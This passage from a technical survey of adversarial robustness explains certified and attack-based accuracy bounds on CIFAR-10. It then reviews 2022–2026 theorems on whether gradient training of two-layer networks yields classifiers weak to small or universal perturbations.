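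Xu and Singh ran the same verifier on networks with adversarial but no certified training, again on CIFAR-10 at a budget of 8. It certified an accuracy of 0.0% for ordinary adversarial training, 0.9% for Shafahi and colleagues' universal training and 1.5% for the version with a separate pattern for each class. In Shafahi and colleagues' own tests, a universally trained network still classified 91.8% of images correctly under a universal pattern computed against it. The certified figure is a lower bound on accuracy under the worst pattern and the attack result is an upper bound, so the true accuracy of such a network could lie anywhere from about 1% to about 92%.

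### The missing floor for clean-trained networks

The comparison contains no network trained only on clean data, so it certifies nothing about such networks. Their weakness can be shown without a certificate, by adding a pattern that breaks the network to the test images and counting the errors. Shafahi and colleagues' standard network classified 9.2% of CIFAR-10 images correctly under one pattern at a budget of 8, so no valid certificate for that network on those images could guarantee more than 9.2% accuracy at that budget.

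Nobody in these studies has proved that a standard network is safe at any budget. Mummadi and colleagues' figure of 14.9 for their standard CIFAR-10 network is only an upper limit on its robustness. A certificate at a budget of 1 or 2 could supply a lower limit, but only for the images checked and for changes within that budget. The interval method may also be too loose to give a useful figure for a network that was not trained with it.

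## 2022 to 2026: proofs that gradient training can select a weak network

From 2022 onward, several groups proved results about standard training. They studied two-layer networks on artificial data, a setting simple enough to work out which of the many networks that fit the data gradient training will produce. Certificates and the theorems of 2017 do not connect the weakness to standard training, because certificates cover networks trained with special methods and the theorems start from a finished network whose decision boundaries already have a harmful shape.

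### Where the weights go after the last error

After a network classifies every training example correctly, its loss is still above zero, so training keeps changing the weights. Many settings of the weights fit the data equally well, and implicit bias is the training algorithm's tendency to reach one kind rather than another.

The proofs use a network with a single layer of hidden units:

$$N(x)=\sum_{j} v_j \max(0,\ w_j\cdot x+b_j).$$

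The input $x$ is a list of $d$ numbers, and the sign of $N(x)$ gives the predicted label, +1 or −1. A unit is active on $x$ if $w_j\cdot x+b_j$ is above zero and contributes nothing otherwise. The loss on an example with label $y$ is $\ln(1+e^{-yN(x)})$, the cross-entropy for two classes. Most of the proofs replace gradient descent with gradient flow, an idealised version with infinitely small steps.

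Doubling every weight and offset multiplies the output by four but changes no label. Once all training examples are on the right side, training can therefore lower the loss forever by enlarging the weights, and only the direction in which they grow affects the labels. Lyu and Li (2019) and Ji and Telgarsky (2020) characterised this direction. Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir (2022), in *Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks*, build on their theorem. Once the training loss is low enough, the direction of the weights $\theta$ approaches that of a stationary point of the problem

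$$\min_\theta\ \tfrac12\|\theta\|_2^2 \quad\text{subject to}\quad y_i N(x_i)\ge 1 \ \text{ for every training example } i.$$

Such a point satisfies the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker (KKT) conditions, which generalise the rule that the slope is zero at a minimum. It need not be a minimum, even a local one. For this network, the conditions require that

$$w_j = v_j\sum_i \lambda_i\, y_i\, s_{ij}\, x_i, \qquad \lambda_i\ge 0.$$

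Here $s_{ij}$ is 1 if example $i$ activates unit $j$, 0 if it does not, and between 0 and 1 if the example lies exactly at the unit's activation threshold. The coefficient $\lambda_i$ is zero unless $y_iN(x_i)$ is exactly 1. Each unit's weights are thus a weighted sum of training examples. In a positive unit ($v_j>0$), examples of the positive class are added to this sum and those of the negative class are subtracted.

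### Small weights and large distances

In a linear classifier without an offset, an image's distance from the boundary is its score divided by the length of $w$, so the shortest $w$ that keeps every score at 1 or more also makes the smallest distance as large as possible. In a two-layer network, the smallest $\|\theta\|_2$ that keeps every score at 1 or more may not do this, because the distance depends on the units that are active near the image or about to become active, while $\|\theta\|_2$ counts the weights of all units equally.

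Vardi and colleagues illustrate this with $d$ training examples at right angles to one another, each of length $\sqrt d$, half in each class. They compare two hand-built networks with one unit per example and $v_j=y_j$.

| | Robust network | Network with smaller weights |
|---|---|---|
| Weights of unit $j$ | $2x_j/d$ | $x_j/d$ |
| Offset of unit $j$ | −1 | 0 |
| Output on training examples | correct, +1 or −1 | correct, +1 or −1 |
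| Sum of all squared weights and offsets | $2d+4$ | $d+1$ |
| Change needed to flip a label | at least $\sqrt d/2$ | at most $2\sqrt2$ |

The negative offset in the robust network keeps each unit off until an input comes close to its own example. Without the offset, every example lies exactly at the activation threshold of all the other units, so a small change can switch on many of them at once. Adding $4/d$ times each of the $d/2$ negative examples to a positive example raises each negative unit's output from 0 to $4/d$. Together these units subtract 2, so the network's output falls from 1 to −1. The change has length $2\sqrt2$, or about 2.8, however large $d$ is. By contrast, with the 3,072 dimensions of a CIFAR-10 image, the robust network withstands any change shorter than 27.7.

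### One vector for every training example

The comparison shows that a weaker network can have the larger margin in weight space, but not that training ends up at a weak network. The main theorem of Vardi and colleagues addresses whether it does.

They assume $m$ training examples of length $\sqrt d$ that are nearly at right angles. If $p$ is the largest absolute inner product between any two of them, the theorem requires

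$$m\le\frac{d+1}{3(p+1)}.$$

This condition allows roughly $\sqrt d$ examples when they are drawn in random directions. A robust network exists under a much weaker condition, which is that no inner product between two different examples exceeds $\rho d$ in absolute value, for some $\rho$ below 1. A network with one unit per example then classifies them all correctly and resists every change of length up to $\tfrac{1-\rho}{4}\sqrt d$.

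Gradient flow nevertheless arrives at a weak network. Let $c$ be the smaller class's share of the examples. For every network that satisfies the KKT conditions, there is a vector

$$z=\eta\sum_i y_i x_i, \qquad \|z\|_2 = O\!\left(\sqrt{\frac{d}{c^2m}}\right),$$

with $\eta>0$, such that subtracting $z$ flips the label of every positive training example and adding $z$ flips the label of every negative one. The symbol $O$ hides a constant factor. The result holds for any number of hidden units and any starting weights from which training fits the data. The same $z$ also works for every network that gradient flow might reach on these data, which resembles the transfer of universal perturbations between networks.

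The proof for a positive example runs as follows. Write $u$ for the sum $\sum_i y_ix_i$.

1. Every training example has an output of exactly +1 or −1. An example beyond that limit would have $\lambda_i=0$, so its output could come only from its slight overlaps with other examples. Those would need coefficients so large that they broke the conditions themselves.
2. Because a positive unit adds positive examples and subtracts negative ones, its weights never point away from $u$. Subtracting a multiple of $u$ therefore cannot raise the input to any positive unit, and cannot lower the input to any negative unit.
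3. A negative unit may be switched off at first, so that raising its input has no effect. The KKT conditions limit how far below zero its input can be, and the first part of the push brings every negative unit to the edge of its active region.
4. The rest of the push raises the combined output of the negative units by at least 2. Their weights can't be too small for this, because the same units have to produce an output of −1 on the negative examples. The network's output therefore falls from 1 to −1 or lower.

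More training examples make the network weaker because each one adds a direction that the network responds to. If the examples are at right angles to each other, $u$ has length $\sqrt{md}$, but the multiple of $u$ that the attack needs shrinks roughly in proportion to $1/m$. The length of $z$ therefore shrinks roughly as $\sqrt{d/m}$.

### The theorem with 1,000 examples

Suppose that there are 3,072 dimensions and 1,000 training examples exactly at right angles, 500 in each class. The theorem allows up to 1,024, so it applies. Its bound on the length of $z$ is

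$$\sqrt{\frac{3{,}072}{0.5^2\times 1{,}000}}\approx 3.5$$

times a constant that the theorem leaves unstated. The guaranteed radius of the robust network is $\sqrt{3{,}072}/4$, or about 13.9. Whether the theorem separates the two networks at this size thus depends on the constant. The general proof gives $18\sqrt2$, about 25, which makes the bound 89. That is useless here, since two training examples are only 78 apart.

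The proof's intermediate steps give a better figure for exact right angles and balanced classes:

$$\|z\|_2\approx 4\sqrt{\frac dm}+3\sqrt{\frac md}\approx 8.7.$$

A vector $z$ of length 8.7 can fool any network that gradient flow can reach, while the robust network withstands every change up to a length of at least 13.9. The vector is about 16% as long as a training example, whereas the 2016 patterns were about 4% as long as an average photograph. The gap between the two networks grows with dimension. With 150,528 dimensions, as in an ImageNet photograph, and 50,000 examples at right angles, $z$ still has length 8.7, or 2.2% of an example's length, but the robust network withstands every change up to length 97.

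Real image collections don't meet the theorem's conditions. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images, almost 50 times as many as the theorem allows in 3,072 dimensions, even if the images were all exactly perpendicular to each other. Raw photographs are also far from perpendicular, because pixel values are never negative and any two bright pictures have a large inner product.

Vardi and colleagues give a version for data sets of any size. It places the conditions only on the examples for which the trained network outputs exactly +1 or −1, and $z$ then flips those examples. It is hard to tell before training whether those examples will meet the conditions.

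They also ran experiments on larger data sets, training networks with 1,000 hidden units on randomly labeled points drawn in random directions in $d$ dimensions, with $d$ between 100 and 1,000. The number of points ranged from $d^{0.5}$ to $d^{1.5}$, and the upper limit is about 31,600 for $d=1{,}000$. In every setting, at least 92% of the points had outputs within 10% of the smallest one, and a vector much shorter than $\sqrt d$, built as in the theorem, flipped the predicted labels of all these points. Changing the number of hidden units from 100 to 8,000 made almost no difference.

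The weakness therefore extends well beyond the theorem's limit on $m$. But for the largest data sets, the robust network in the proof would need one unit per point, far more than the trained network's 1,000 units, so those runs don't show that training failed to find a robust network of the same size. With random labels, there is also nothing to learn that would apply to new points.

### A sign that depends on the class

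Vardi and colleagues connect their vector $z$ with universal perturbations. The same $z$ works on all examples, but only if the attacker subtracts it from positive examples and adds it to negative ones, so the perturbation is not a single fixed pattern.

The second step of the proof makes clear what happens with a fixed sign. It concerns the weights alone and holds for any input, so

$$N(x-z)\le N(x)\quad\text{for every } x.$$

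Subtracting $z$ from all the training examples flips the predicted class of every positive one and pushes every negative one further into its own class. With balanced classes the error rate is exactly 50%, the same as for the tint classifier and equal to the ceiling for two-class linear classifiers. A different fixed pattern might cause more errors in a nonlinear network, but the theorem doesn't provide one.

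The result still proves universal weakness. In the example with 1,000 points and a budget of 8.7, the trained network has an adversarial error rate of 100% and a universal error rate of at least 50%, while both are zero for the robust network. But the proven 50% is no worse than guessing between two labels, and it is far below the measurements on ImageNet, where one pattern changes more than 90% of the labels.

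### New points from the same clusters

The earlier result also covers only attacks on the training points, whereas a universal perturbation has to work on new images. Frei, Vardi and colleagues (2023), in *The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias*, extended the result to new points by assuming that the data form $k$ clusters. Each cluster has a fixed label and a centre of length $\sqrt d$, and the centres are nearly at right angles to each other. A data point is a randomly chosen centre plus random noise with standard deviation $\sigma\le1$ in each dimension. At $\sigma=1$, the noise is about as long as the centre.

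With slightly more than $k$ training points, about $k\ln^2 d$, any network that satisfies the KKT conditions classifies almost all new points correctly. This holds even if it has many more weights than training examples, so implicit bias protects it from harmful overfitting. A network with one unit per cluster is also accurate, and it resists changes up to $\sqrt d/8$ on almost all new points. The trained network does not. Some vector

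$$z=\eta\sum_{j=1}^{k}y^{(j)}\mu^{(j)},\qquad \|z\|_2=O\!\left(\sqrt{\frac{d}{c^2k}}\right),$$

where $\mu^{(j)}$ and $y^{(j)}$ are the centre and label of cluster $j$ and $c$ is now the smaller class's share of the clusters, flips almost every new point when the attacker subtracts $yz$.

A linear classifier shows where the factor of $\sqrt k$ comes from. If its weights are the label-weighted sum of the centres divided by $d$, its score on a typical point is of order 1 and its slope is about $\sqrt{k/d}$, so a perturbation of size about $\sqrt{d/k}$ reverses the sign. The robust network responds to only one cluster's direction near each point. Frei and colleagues proved that the trained network responds to all $k$ directions, much as the linear classifier does. Goodfellow and colleagues attributed adversarial examples to excessive linearity in 2014, and the trained network here is weak for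 a closely related reason.

The attacker again subtracts $yz$, so the sign of the perturbation depends on the class $y$, which the attacker has to know. A single fixed vector is certain to make the network misclassify images from only one of the two classes.

The theorem also applies only in very high dimensions. Its main condition is

$$k\Big(\max_{i\ne j}|\mu^{(i)}\cdot\mu^{(j)}|+4\sigma\sqrt d\ln d+1\Big)\le\frac{d-4\sigma\sqrt d\ln d+1}{10}.$$

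The theorem describes what happens as the dimension and the number of clusters grow, and it gives no useful figure for images of ordinary size. With $\sigma=1$ and centres at right angles, two clusters require about 1.4 million dimensions, nine times as many as an ImageNet photograph has. If the noise is small enough to give each cluster a radius of about 1, 3,072 dimensions allow nine clusters. When those are split four to five, the bound on $z$ is 42 times an unstated constant, while the robust radius is 6.9.

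### Learning the average of several features

The KKT conditions describe the end of infinitely long training. In *Feature Averaging*, Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) instead studied a finite number of steps of ordinary gradient descent on similar clusters, with centres exactly at right angles. They fixed the output weights $v_j$ and trained only the hidden layer, starting from very small random values.

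After training, every positive unit points along the average of the positive centres, and every negative unit along the average of the negative ones. A network with hundreds of units then behaves as if it had only two. It is almost perfectly accurate on clean data but almost never correct when inputs change by order $\sqrt{d/k}$, although a robust network could withstand changes of order $\sqrt d$.

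The proof assumes that the dimension is at least of order $k^{10}$ and the number of training points at least of order $k^7$, where $k$ is the number of clusters. If the hidden constants were 1, ten clusters would need ten billion dimensions. Li and colleagues saw the same averaging in a simulation with ten clusters, 3,072 dimensions and 1,000 points, so the true requirements are probably much milder.

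Li and colleagues then trained the network to predict which of the $k$ clusters a point came from, instead of which of the two classes it belonged to. To get back to two classes, they added up the probabilities of the clusters in each. They proved that gradient descent now learns each cluster centre separately and that the resulting classifier withstands changes of order $\sqrt d$, the best possible. They also constructed a network that identifies the clusters correctly but fails under changes of order $\sqrt{d/k}$, so the detailed labels alone don't guarantee robustness. In this setting, the implicit bias of gradient descent leads training to the robust network instead.

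Real images gave a similar result. Li and colleagues used ResNet-18 networks to sort CIFAR-10 images into two groups of five classes and MNIST digits into odd and even. Networks trained on all ten original labels were more robust at these two-way tasks than networks trained on only two labels. The attack computed a separate change for each image, so the experiment bears on universal perturbations only indirectly. Detailed labels are also not enough in practice, because ImageNet networks learn 1,000 labels and are still vulnerable. However, an ImageNet class may itself contain several clusters, such as the same animal seen from different sides.

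### A different unit, a robust network

Min and Vidal (2024), in *Can Implicit Bias Imply Adversarial Robustness?*, kept the two labels and changed the hidden units. They replaced the usual output $\max(0,w_j\cdot x)$ with

$$\frac{\max(0,\ w_j\cdot x)^p}{\|w_j\|_2^{\,p-1}},$$

which they call a polynomial ReLU. For an input of length 1, this multiplies the usual output by the $(p-1)$-th power of the cosine of the angle between $x$ and $w_j$. With $p=3$, an input at 60 degrees to the unit's weights produces only a quarter of the usual response.

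The change matters early in training, when the weights are tiny and mainly turn towards the data. With ordinary units ($p=1$), all the examples that activate a unit pull on its direction equally, so the unit turns towards their average. With $p=3$ or more, the examples closest to the unit's current direction pull hardest, so the unit tends to settle on one cluster.

In Min and Vidal's scaled data, the $K$ cluster centres have length 1 and lie at right angles to each other. If the noise is low enough, the averaging network fails at input changes of about $1/\sqrt K$. The network with one direction per cluster fails at about $\sqrt2/2$, which is half the distance between two centres. For ten clusters, these values are about 0.32 and 0.71.

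These radii are for networks that they wrote down explicitly. In 2024 it was still a conjecture that training from small weights reaches those networks, and Min and Vidal supported it with an analysis of early training and with simulations. Li and colleagues proved the half of the conjecture about ordinary units, in a slightly different setting. Min and Vidal proved the other half in a 2025 paper. According to *On the Rate of Convergence of GD in Non-linear Neural Networks* (Smorodinsky, Gimpelson and Safran, 2026), that paper proves that gradient flow with polynomial units finds robust classifiers on clustered data.

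The theory explained less on real images. Min and Vidal trained a network with 500 hidden units to tell odd from even MNIST digits. As $p$ rose, the network became more robust to per-image attacks, and its clean accuracy improved slightly. But the units did not learn individual digits, so the gain in robustness must have had another source. They suspect that the hidden layer preserves more of the differences between images.

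### Robust in the limit, but slowly

Whether gradient training leads to a robust network is a separate question from how long it takes. Smorodinsky and colleagues studied the second in the smallest possible case, with two hidden units and two training examples, −1 with a negative label and +1 with a positive label. The network is

$$N(x)=\max(0,w_1x+b_1)-\max(0,w_2x+b_2).$$

The best decision boundary is at 0, a distance of 1 from both examples. Here the margin in weight space and the distance in input space agree, and both gradient flow and ordinary gradient descent move the boundary to 0 in the limit.

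Late in training, the boundary lies at

$$x^*=\frac{b_2-b_1}{w_1-w_2}.$$

The numerator converges to a constant that depends on the starting weights. The denominator grows like the logarithm of the number of steps $t$, because the gradient shrinks exponentially as the scores rise. For almost all starting weights, the distance from the best boundary therefore falls in proportion to $1/\ln t$, so the number of steps needed to reach a distance of $\epsilon$ grows exponentially with $1/\epsilon$.

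With a standard random start, the offsets are zero and the boundary is already in the best place. Training first moves it away and then slowly brings it back. In more than 10% of successful runs, the numerator settles at 1 or more. For the boundary to come within 0.01 of the best place, the denominator must then reach at least 100. At the step size used in the simulations, that would take more than $10^{40}$ steps.

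By the same formula, a run with a numerator of 1 would be within roughly 8% of the best distance after a million steps, so the slow part of training concerns only a small remaining loss of robustness. The result matters more as a warning about theorems that describe where the weights end up after infinite time, as those of Vardi, Frei and their colleagues also do. To get close to that state in their experiments, Vardi and colleagues raised the learning rate by 10% every 100 steps and continued until the loss was below $10^{-30}$. Ordinary image classifiers stop training long before that, so they may not have the properties that hold in the limit.

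### From clusters to photographs

The conclusions differ because the settings do.

| Result | Data and labels | Hidden units and training | Network reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vardi and colleagues | Nearly perpendicular points, two labels | Ordinary units, limit of gradient flow | Weak on training points |
| Frei and colleagues | Nearly perpendicular clusters, two labels | Ordinary units, limit of gradient flow | Accurate but weak on new points |
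| Li and colleagues | Perpendicular clusters, two labels | Ordinary units, finite gradient descent from tiny weights | Accurate but weak on new points |
| Li and colleagues | Same clusters, one label per cluster | Ordinary units, finite gradient descent from tiny weights | Accurate and robust |
| Min and Vidal | Perpendicular clusters, two labels | Polynomial units, gradient flow from tiny weights | Accurate and robust (conjectured in 2024) |
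| Smorodinsky and colleagues | Two points on a line | Two ordinary units, gradient descent | Robust, but slow to reach the best boundary |

In every row on clusters, a robust network exists and the training loss contains only clean examples. Changing the units or the labels is enough to make training produce a robust network instead of a weak one. Whether minimising the clean loss by gradient steps selects a weak network therefore depends on the combination of units, data and labels.

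All six results concern networks with one hidden layer. In experiments, universal perturbations fooled networks with eight to 152 layers, most of them convolutional, and up to 1,000 classes. None of the six theorems covers training such a network on photographs or provides a universal perturbation for more than two classes.

*Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (Daniely and Mehalel, 2026) is the closest theoretical work on convolutional networks, but it covers only networks with random, untrained weights. For any fixed input of $n$ numbers, most of them not close to zero, a single gradient step flips the sign of the output with a probability of at least 95%. The step's length is about a constant times $1/\sqrt n$ of the input's length, which is 1.8% times that constant for a CIFAR-10 image. Daniely and Mehalel assume a fixed number of layers, a width that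 doesn't increase too much from one layer to the next, and smooth units instead of the usual ones. The step depends on the input, so the perturbation is specific to each image, not universal. Vardi and colleagues also caution that properties of random networks may not hold after training.
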